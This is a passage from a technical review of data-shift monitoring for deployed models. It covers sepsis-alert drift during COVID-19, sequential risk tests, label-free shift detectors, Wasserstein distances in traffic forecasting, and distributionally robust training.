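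They then trained the network to minimize W1 directly. Training became stable, and detection was best when W1 was lowest. The resulting detector matched or outperformed the earlier normalized autoencoders across a range of simulated semivisible jets. It also worked in reverse, detecting top-quark jets after training on semivisible ones.

Several conditions favoured W1 here. It compared two full distributions, using batches of 4,096 jets, and each jet had only eight features. The physicists had rescaled the features to a common distribution, so no single unit of measurement dominated the ground metric. Even so, computing W1 took about 90% of the training time. Once trained, the detector needs only the reconstruction error to score a new jet, so it runs as fast as an ordinary autoencoder. The CMS Collaboration suggests replacing W1 with the sliced distance for data with many more features.

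## Monitoring clinical models in hospitals

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used Epic Systems model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that the model was raising false alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients (covariate shift). The pandemic had also changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept drift), since a fever could now come from the coronavirus.

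Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that a hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision because nurses had reported that there were too many alerts.

Wong and colleagues then counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

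| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

A simple test on the model's outputs could have detected this shift. If 9% of patients normally trigger an alert, 21 alerts among 100 patients would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

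Such a test could not have shown that the model was performing worse. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would amount to only 14% of the reduced number of patients. The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker new patients, false alarms, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and Finlayson and colleagues give no error rates, so the published figures do not show how much of the increase was spurious. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when hospitals are short-staffed.

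### Why hospitals watch inputs

A hospital can't measure a model's accuracy until it knows what happened to the patients. For a prediction of death within 14 days, that means waiting two weeks. Other labels require a doctor to review the patient's records.

Treatment also changes the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents this in half of them. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so the model appears to get worse because staff act on it. The definition of an outcome can also change. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented diagnoses of sepsis rose measurably when hospitals received different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death.

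Inputs are available immediately, and treatment given after an alert cannot change the inputs that triggered it. But it is hard to predict which clinical changes will be detected as a shift. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, among the changes that can mislead a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system that found no data shift at two hospitals that had adopted this test. At another hospital, the system detected shifts when the numbers of two other blood tests changed.

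Slow changes can also do harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how well a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 performs on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did on patients from 2008–2010.

### Two questions, two tests

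Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace informal checks with tests that have known error rates. They cite a 2024 review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. Clinicians may notice a decline in a model's performance only after it has caused harm, and average accuracy can hide a decline in one group of patients.

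Dolin and colleagues turn their distinction between a shift and a harmful shift into two null hypotheses:

no data shift: P = Q

no unacceptable loss of performance: M(P) − M(Q) ≤ τ

Here P and Q are the distributions before and after deployment, M is a measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest drop in M the hospital will tolerate. A variant tests whether M(Q) has fallen below a fixed minimum, regardless of M(P). If the data-shift test is significant, the hospital runs the performance test, then looks for the patients most affected.

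Testing for shift before testing performance saves labels only if the shift test uses inputs alone. Such a test can miss shifts in high-dimensional data and always misses pure concept drift, so the hospital may never run the performance test.

Dolin and colleagues also propose testing for changes in the joint distribution of patients' features and the model's correctness. Suppose a model used to be wrong for 10% of patients in every age group, and is now wrong for 4% of younger patients and 16% of older ones. If the two groups are equally large, average accuracy is unchanged, but the joint distribution has changed.

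The claim that the performance test is useful for demonstrating sustained performance is too strong. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence of harm, but failing to reject it may only mean there were too few labels. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. With 50 labelled patients and a 5% false-alarm rate, an exact test would detect the excessive loss only about 19% of the time. To demonstrate safety, the hospital would have to make unacceptable loss the null hypothesis and collect enough data to reject it.

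### A risk test that can run indefinitely

A hospital will want to test repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. With independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 93% within a year. A Bonferroni correction could keep this chance below 5% indefinitely by using a stricter level each week, but under one standard schedule the level in week 52 would be about 0.00001, making real harm very hard to detect.

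Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this problem with a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Their test tracks the risk, which is the model's average loss, such as its error rate. It works as follows:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed maximum, a tolerance ε, and a limit δ on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.
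2. Use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original risk.
3. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound L on the average risk since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U + ε.

If the risk has not risen by more than ε, a false alarm can happen only if U or L is wrong. The user chooses the bounds so that U has at most a δ/2 probability of being wrong, and L has at most a δ/2 probability of ever being wrong during the test. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the test runs.

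One way to construct the lower bound L is through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model is wrong for at most 10% of patients. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 in such a game to 1/20. A hospital can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the error rate is 20%, the alarm takes roughly 75 patients on average, and if it is 15%, roughly 500. To find L, the hospital plays a version of this game against every possible value of the risk and takes the smallest value for which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

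The betting bound assumes a constant risk. For risks that drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which applies to the average risk since deployment. This average responds slowly to a late failure. If a model has a 10% error rate for 1,000 patients and a 30% error rate afterwards, its average error rate does not pass 15% until another 333 patients have arrived. Starting a new test at every time step would make the monitor more responsive, but it would give the much weaker guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, or 20 steps for a δ of 5%.

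In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. In another, they added fog to CIFAR-10 photographs. The network gave a set of possible labels for each image, and the test tracked how often the set left out the correct one. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

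The same study also examined conformal test martingales, which use a similar betting method to detect any change in the data. Even with access to the true labels, they responded in much the same way to slow harmless drift as to slow harmful drift.

None of these experiments used medical data. In hospitals, the test could use labels that arrive late, but its alarms would then be late too. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If staff prevent an outcome that the model predicted, the prediction counts as an error, so the test may raise an alarm because the model is useful. The guarantee on false alarms applies to the recorded error rate, which may differ from the error rate the model would have had if patients had not been treated.

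### Testing for harm without new labels

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron that needs no labels from deployment. It trains a second classifier to perform as well as the deployed model on the original data but disagree with it about the new patients. If a model was trained only on younger adults, many classifiers could fit those patients equally well and still disagree about an 80-year-old. The training data therefore give little reason to trust the model's prediction for that patient.

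Training the second classifier minimizes

loss on the training data + λ × disagreement loss on the new inputs

With two classes, the disagreement loss is the ordinary loss with the deployed model's predictions reversed. With more classes, it is lowest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes the model did not choose. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(n + 1) for n new inputs. By their counting argument, disagreeing on all the new inputs then matters less than getting one more training example right, so accuracy on the training data takes priority.

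The full test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to disagree with the model on the new inputs, stopping if its accuracy on separate validation data falls by more than 5%.
2. Remove the inputs on which it disagrees and train another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Calculate the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagreed with the model.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 samples of the same size from the original distribution, and raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs is above the 95th percentile of these results.

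The last step is necessary because a flexible classifier can also learn to disagree about ordinary patients. A hospital can carry out this step before deployment. A variant of the test uses entropy instead of the share of disagreements. Entropy measures how evenly the classifiers' average prediction is spread over the classes.

Ginsberg and colleagues evaluated Detectron on tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and on heart-disease records from several countries. Both shifts were harmful. The table shows how often each test detected them with 10, 20 or 50 patients or images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

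| Test | Slides, 10 | 20 | 50 | Heart records, 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on class probabilities | 16% | 38% | 87% | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 59% | 59% | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 42% | 62% | 69% | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% | 45% | 88% | 100% |

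Detectron detected a shift from ten slides, but these results don't show that it ignores harmless shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using data with no shift, and every shift in their main comparison was harmful. They also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the original model's class is too limited, because the new classifiers must belong to the same class. Like any test that uses only inputs, Detectron cannot detect pure concept drift, so it could have missed the change in what a fever meant at Michigan.

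An alarm may itself cause harm. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that if a model passes the test at two hospitals but fails it at a third, the third hospital's patients may receive worse care. They recommend collecting more diverse training data instead of relying on the alarm.

### Reducing the need for data and labels

Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new classifiers for every test. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep sensitive records for this purpose. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which removes both requirements. D3M gives the deployed network a random final layer, which can produce many alternative predictions for each patient. It draws sets of predictions for a batch, finds the set that disagrees most with the model's usual answers, and compares that disagreement rate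 with rates from earlier, unshifted batches.

D3M was tested on hospital records with a model that predicted death within 14 days. When the model was trained on patients from before 2018 and applied to later ones, its performance barely changed. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other tests raised more. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied to data that included older patients, its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives. These results are better evidence than Detectron's that a test can separate harmful from harmless shifts, although they come from one data set.

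D3M was less reliable in small samples. On the heart-disease records, it detected 38% of shifts with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs. The comparison with Detectron gives D3M an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while their figures for Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. They also left out the stronger entropy version of Detectron.

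Other researchers have tried to make the sequential test less dependent on labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a version that uses none from deployment. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such methods rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check. They combine a few true labels with many synthetic labels from another model:

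estimated risk = synthetic risk on unlabelled cases + (true risk − synthetic risk) on labelled cases

Suppose the error rate measured with synthetic labels is 6% among unlabelled patients and 5% among labelled patients, but the true rate among labelled patients is 9%. The corrected estimate for the unlabelled patients is then 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%. The correction removes the bias on average, however poor the synthetic labels are, and good ones make the estimate less variable. The full method also adjusts the weight given to the synthetic labels.

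In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm about 160 steps later and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test about 200 steps later, while a method without labels never did. The gain is useful but modest, and a hospital that obtained one label a day would still wait more than five months for an alarm after the risk passed that level. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. They tested the method on images, a language model and a telecommunications system, but not on patients' records.

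### What the FDA asks for

The US FDA recommends monitoring after deployment. Its draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is marked as nonbinding and "Not for Implementation". HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the FDA's advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Companies may include such a plan in their application to market a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025). The FDA has put the final version of the guidance on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish.

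In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on updating models, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which covers plans that describe future changes to a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can make a change covered by its plan without a further submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. These plans include performance requirements, but the FDA's recommendations about their contents are nonbinding.

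The FDA has also asked for advice on detecting shifts. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until December 1, 2025, asked which metrics people use to monitor devices, how they define a decline in performance, and what triggers a closer evaluation. It mentions detecting changes in inputs and outputs but names no distance or threshold, and it states that it is not guidance. The questions suggest that the agency had not yet settled on a standard measure. A hospital that adopts one of these tests therefore has to justify its own tolerance, based on how much additional error is safe for its patients.

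## Ranking shifts by severity for traffic forecasters

An engineer who forecasts traffic at hundreds of road sensors faces many shifts at once, such as weekends and quiet hours, and has to decide which to investigate first. W1 seems suited to this because it measures the size of each shift. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested whether ranking shifts by distance matches ranking them by lost accuracy.

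Bishi and colleagues studied Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of data and can then forecast a new series from its recent history. They kept both models frozen, so neither was trained on the study's traffic data.

### Nine shifts on three road networks

The data come from 1,248 sensors. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record traffic speed every five minutes, and LargeST-SD records flow, the number of vehicles that pass in 15 minutes. The models use the last 512 readings from a sensor to forecast the next 12.

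Each network has three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak hours (7–10 a.m. and 4–7 p.m.) to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a cluster in another location. For the first two, Bishi and colleagues computed W1 for each sensor and averaged the results. For the third, they compared each sensor in the cluster with the pooled readings of the sensors outside it. They measured harm as the change in mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and reading.

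| Network | Shift | W1 | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (mph) | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | New location | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY (mph) | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | New location | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD (vehicles) | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
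| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | New location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

On LargeST-SD, the weekend shift had the lowest W1 but was the only shift that raised the error. Off-peak hours had the highest W1, yet the error fell by about a third. An engineer who checked the shifts from highest to lowest W1 would therefore reach the harmful one last.

Some of these figures are uncertain. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the calendar days, the 95% interval for the weekend rise on LargeST-SD was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM. Grouping the LargeST-SD sensors into a different number of clusters could also turn the improvement at a new location into a loss.

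To compare networks with different units, Bishi and colleagues divided each W1 by the largest W1 on the same network. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between severity and the change in error, averaged over the two models. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Across the nine settings it was −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. The KS statistic gave −0.25 and the difference in means gave −0.41, both with even higher p-values.

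The study therefore found no positive relation between distance and harm, but it did not establish a negative one. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.9 to +0.3 for a correlation of −0.47 from nine points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because settings on the same network share sensors.

The correlation is negative because off-peak hours have the highest W1 on every network, but traffic is easier to forecast then. Among the other six settings, the correlation calculated from the table is +0.14. Bishi and colleagues corrected for difficulty by comparing the models with a historical average, a baseline that uses typical past readings. The correlation between severity and the models' loss of skill relative to this baseline was +0.02. Weekends on LargeST-SD still showed the largest loss of skill. The new location on METR-LA no longer counted as a failure, because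 the baseline lost more accuracy there than the models did.

Whether the shift with the highest W1 did any harm also depends on the error measure. In off-peak hours on LargeST-SD, Chronos-2's error fell by 34% when measured in vehicles but rose by 63% relative to the traffic, because few vehicles pass at those times. With relative error, the correlation was −0.12.

### Why a forecaster can ignore a large shift

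Bishi and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the models prepare their inputs. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the recent readings and divides by their standard deviation, makes a forecast on this standardized scale, and then converts the forecast back. If x is the list of recent readings, m(x) their mean and s(x) their standard deviation, the forecast is

f(x) = s(x) · g( (x − m(x)) / s(x) ) + m(x)

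where g is the network that works on standardized readings. Every forecaster of this form is affine-equivariant, which means that for any a > 0 and any b,

f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b

To prove this, multiply every reading by a and add b. The mean becomes a · m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a · s(x). The standardized readings are then

(ax + b − a · m(x) − b) / (a · s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

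These are the same as before, so g gives the same output. Converting that output back with the new mean and standard deviation gives

a · s(x) · g( (x − m(x)) / s(x) ) + a · m(x) + b = a · f(x) + b

Adding b to every reading, past and future, gives a W1 of |b| between the old and new readings but leaves the model's error unchanged. Suppose a sensor counts 40, 50 and 60 vehicles, the model forecasts 70, and 66 then pass, for an error of 4. If every reading were 1,000 higher, the model would forecast 1,070 and the sensor would count 1,066. W1 would be 1,000, but the error would still be 4. This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, which only limits how much the loss can rise.

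A change of scale can even reduce the measured error. If traffic halves at every moment, the forecasts and their errors also halve. W1 is then half the average flow, but the study's measure would show a 50% fall in error.

The released models behave almost exactly as the proof implies. Doubling a set of real readings exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to the readings changed its error by 0.78%, which Bishi and colleagues attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM standardizes with running statistics instead, and its error changed by less than one part in five million.

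The proof shows that a large W1 can be harmless, but this does not fully explain the nine results. If level and scale were the only problem, distances should predict harm better once the readings are standardized. Bishi and colleagues standardized them, and the correlations with harm were still negative, at −0.56 for W1 and −0.44 for KS.

One probable reason is that the proof requires past and future readings to change together. On LargeST-SD, the model's input is 512 readings, which cover 128 hours, so it includes weekdays even for a weekend forecast and several rush hours even for an off-peak one. Standardizing these inputs does not remove the difference between the hours being forecast. The proof fits a new location better, since a busier road may be busier at all hours.

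Another likely reason is that these distances ignore the order of the readings. Suppose flow rises through 10, 20, 30 and 40 on weekday mornings but falls through 40, 30, 20 and 10 at weekends. The two sets of values are identical, so W1 is zero with or without standardization, even though a model that predicts the weekday pattern would be badly wrong at weekends.

### The Saturday failure

The weekend failure on LargeST-SD occurred mostly on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's error was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays. The 128-hour input may explain this, because on a Saturday it contains almost only weekday data, while on a Sunday it also includes the previous day.

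Shortening the models' history to 48 hours changed the weekend error by only about 3%, and shortening it to 24 hours increased the error. Bishi and colleagues also added a component to Chronos-2 that adjusted itself to each new input. It improved weekday forecasts but raised the average weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles.

Including weekends in the training data made a much larger difference. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a network designed for road sensors, on two samples of equal size. Its weekend error was 29.3 vehicles when it was trained only on weekdays and 15.4 when the sample included weekends.

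Operators who want to keep a frozen model can switch to the historical average at weekends, when its error was 21.6 vehicles, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. A rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends beat both frozen models. Bishi and colleagues chose this rule using validation data with known outcomes. Such outcomes are easy to get in traffic forecasting, because even the furthest ahead of the 12 forecasts can be compared with the actual reading three hours later. Operators can therefore track errors by day and hour instead of inferring them from a distribution-shift distance.

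All this evidence comes from two models and one kind of data. The models may also have been trained on some of that data, since PEMS-BAY and LargeST appear in at least one public training collection for time-series models. This would probably affect results on both the normal and shifted readings, because they come from the same network.

### When distance does track loss

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, found a positive relation. They compared 30 datasets from areas such as electricity, weather and web traffic. They cut each dataset into windows of equal length and approximated the windows by a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For two Gaussians, W2 has a closed form:

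W2² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They then trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, on each dataset in turn and tested them on the others. For the two training datasets they highlight, one of road traffic and one of electricity use, the correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60. When they trained Lag-Llama on hourly Uber data, the correlation was negative.

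Both studies can be right because they use distances for different tasks. Road traffic differs from rainfall or exchange rates in many ways, so a crude distance may be enough to separate related from unrelated data. Ranking weekends against quiet hours on the same roads requires finer distinctions. Bishi and colleagues suggest that differences in level and scale contribute strongly to distances between separate datasets. The studies also use different distances. Chen and colleagues compare whole windows, and the covariance matrix records how each reading varies with earlier ones, so their distance retains some information about order.

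In a larger follow-up, *DISC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relation. They used 46 datasets and kept 14 of them for the final test. They fine-tuned two forecasters, Time-MoE and Lag-Llama, on one dataset and tested them on another, either directly or after adapting them to the new data.

| Distance | Time-MoE, direct | Lag-Llama, direct | Time-MoE, adapted | Lag-Llama, adapted | Average |
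|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Wasserstein | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Transport cost between samples | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| MMD | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The table shows correlations with forecasting loss. The transport distance between samples did worst on average, perhaps because Liu and colleagues represented each dataset by only 100 windows of 16 readings, which is very little data for estimating a distance in 16 dimensions. The Gaussian version requires estimating only means and covariances.

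No single measure was best in all four tasks, so Liu and colleagues learned a weighted combination for each task, which raised the average correlation to 0.60. Learning the weights requires measured losses on other datasets, the kind of evidence that a distance is supposed to replace. Liu and colleagues also point out that the loss partly reflects how hard the new data are to forecast, whatever the model was trained on. A high correlation may therefore partly reflect difficulty, just as off-peak hours on the road networks had lower errors because they were easier to forecast.

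### Predicting a classifier's accuracy without labels

Deng and Zheng (2020) had already faced the same problem with image classifiers. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, they tried to predict accuracy from the Fréchet distance, which applies the formula for W2² above to a classifier's representations of images. They made thousands of test sets by changing the backgrounds, colours and angles of labelled images, so they could measure the classifier's accuracy on each. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, so accuracy usually fell as distance grew.

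They then fitted a straight line to these results and used it to predict accuracy on real collections. For Caltech, which contains photographs of objects, the line predicted 79.8%, but the true accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech's plain backgrounds made its images very different from the training photographs but also easier to classify, so the direction of a shift evidently matters as well as its size. A neural network given the means and covariances as well as the distance came closer, predicting 89.4%.

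In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues compared such distances with the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Average confidence is a simple estimate of accuracy, but classifiers are often overconfident on new data, so the researchers used the fall in average confidence instead. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and 88% average confidence on familiar images, and its average confidence falls to 78% on new ones. Average confidence predicts an accuracy of 78%. The simplest version of the new method subtracts the 10-point fall from the known accuracy and predicts 70%.

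In the main version of their experiment, Guillory and colleagues used artificially altered images to learn how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence, and did the same for each distance. On new kinds of artificial alteration, confidence differences and the Fréchet distance both predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.9 percentage points. On natural shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, the error was 5.0 points for confidence differences, 9.2 for average confidence, and higher still for the Fréchet distance. The strong correlation that Deng and Zheng found on altered images was therefore a poor guide to how the Fréchet distance performs on natural shifts.

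Confidence differences can also give poor estimates of accuracy when classifiers are confident and wrong. This was often the case on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. Accuracy there was on average 87 points below its usual level, and the estimate was off by 39 points.

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) returned to Wasserstein distance in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, but applied it to the classifier's outputs. Their method matches the predicted probabilities for a batch to a set of labels with the same class frequencies as the training data, choosing the matching with the smallest total distance. The average distance between matched pairs is the estimated error rate.

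For example, suppose half the training images were cats and half were dogs, and the classifier now gives every new image a 90% probability of being a cat. Average confidence implies an error rate of 10%. The transport method matches half the images to "dog", at a distance of 0.9 each, and the other half to "cat", at a distance of 0.1 each. It averages these distances to estimate an error rate of 50%, which is correct if half the new images are still dogs. If 90% of them are now cats, the true error rate is 10% and the method raises a false alarm.

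In tests by Lu and colleagues, the more accurate method depended on the kind of shift. When new images showed unfamiliar varieties of known objects, average confidence was off by 31 points in estimating the error rate, and the transport method was off by 18. A version of the transport method that counts how many matched pairs are farther apart than a threshold was off by 10. But on online comments whose label frequencies had changed, the threshold version was off by 4.7 points and average confidence by 1.5.

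Later work has mostly continued to use model outputs. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures and found that the best combined confidence with how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. They describe accuracy as often inconsistently related to distance from the training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applied a transport method to radar. Most of the method's estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate, and errors in the predicted label frequencies affected it less than they affected average confidence.

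*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier's outputs become less reliable just when an estimate is most needed. It therefore supplements them with outputs from CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. Across 18 test sets, the resulting estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, slightly better than the 6.7 for Lu and colleagues' threshold method. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, increased the average error to 7.3 points.

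No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without some assumption about how the labels behave. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods usually assume the relation between input and label has not changed, which rules out concept drift. For traffic, Bishi and colleagues suggest monitoring the width of a model's forecast range in place of confidence, but they have not tested this.

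## Training models against nearby distributions

Instead of waiting to detect a shift, a developer can train a model in advance for shifts that might occur. With a Wasserstein radius of ρ around the training data P, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model's parameters θ to solve this problem:

minimize over θ the value of: max over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q ℓ(θ; Z)

Here Q is any distribution within the radius, Z is a labeled example, and ℓ is the loss. These distributions can't be searched one by one, but a dual form turns the problem into a separate small search around each training point.

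### A price for moving data

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving a training point z₀ to z, and charge a price γ for each unit of cost. The most that can be gained by moving z₀ is then

φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) ]

Take any Q within the radius, and a plan that turns training points Z₀ into points Z from Q at an average cost of at most ρ. Then

E ℓ(θ; Z) = E[ ℓ(θ; Z) − γ c(Z, Z₀) ] + γ E c(Z, Z₀) ≤ E φ_γ(Z₀) + γρ

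This holds at every price, so the worst-case loss is at most the smallest value of the right-hand side. For continuous losses and costs the two are equal:

max over Q of E_Q ℓ(θ; Z) = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + E φ_γ(Z₀) ]

Suppose an alarm should ring for a true reading of 4 but not for 1, 2 or 3, and its threshold is 3.5. The sensor may misread, but whether the alarm should ring depends only on the true reading. The four readings are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 away from the threshold, where the alarm starts to fail. An average movement of 0.25 is enough to push both 3 and 4 to the threshold, so the worst-case error rate at ρ = 0.25 is 50%. The dual gives the same value. For any multiplier γ between 2/3 and 2, only those two readings are worth moving, and the dual objective is 0.25γ + ½(1 − γ/2) = 1/2.

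### When robustness becomes a penalty on the weights

For a linear model the minimum has a simple formula. Let the model predict w·x, let the loss be |y − w·x|, and let the cost be the Euclidean distance that an input moves while its label stays fixed. Moving an input a distance r raises the loss by at most r|w| and costs γr. If γ is at least |w|, no move pays, and φ_γ is the ordinary loss. If γ is smaller, moving the input ever further along w or −w pays without limit, and φ_γ is infinite. The lowest usable price is therefore |w|, which gives

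worst-case loss = average |y − w·x| + ρ|w|

With w = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The norm used in the penalty depends on the ground metric. If the metric measures distance by the largest change in any one feature, the penalty becomes ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.7. Statisticians have long used both penalties to prevent overfitting, so robust training gives a new justification for a familiar way of fitting linear models.

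### A method for neural networks

Such formulas exist only for a limited class of convex losses, which excludes neural networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore fixed the price γ instead of the radius. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, use gradient ascent to find a point z that nearly maximizes ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀). The experiments used 15 ascent steps and the squared Euclidean distance as the cost.
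3. Update the parameters to reduce the loss at z.

The second step works if the loss is smooth and the penalty on squared distance is large. The subtracted penalty then curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards, so the objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. Finding the worst point is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

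The dual also provides a certificate. With high probability, for every radius ρ at once,

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average φ_γ over the training data + an error term of order 1/√n

The certificate avoids the n^(−1/d) rate because it averages a loss instead of estimating a Wasserstein distance. But its error term grows with the complexity of the model, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks. They left this term out of their plots, so the plotted values are useful but not guaranteed.

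On handwritten digits, all the training methods compared reached at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Training against nearby distributions led to the fewest errors under small attacks, but it did worse than the other methods under large ones. Protecting against large changes requires a low penalty for altering the training images, and when the penalty is low, the search for the worst alteration may no longer find it.

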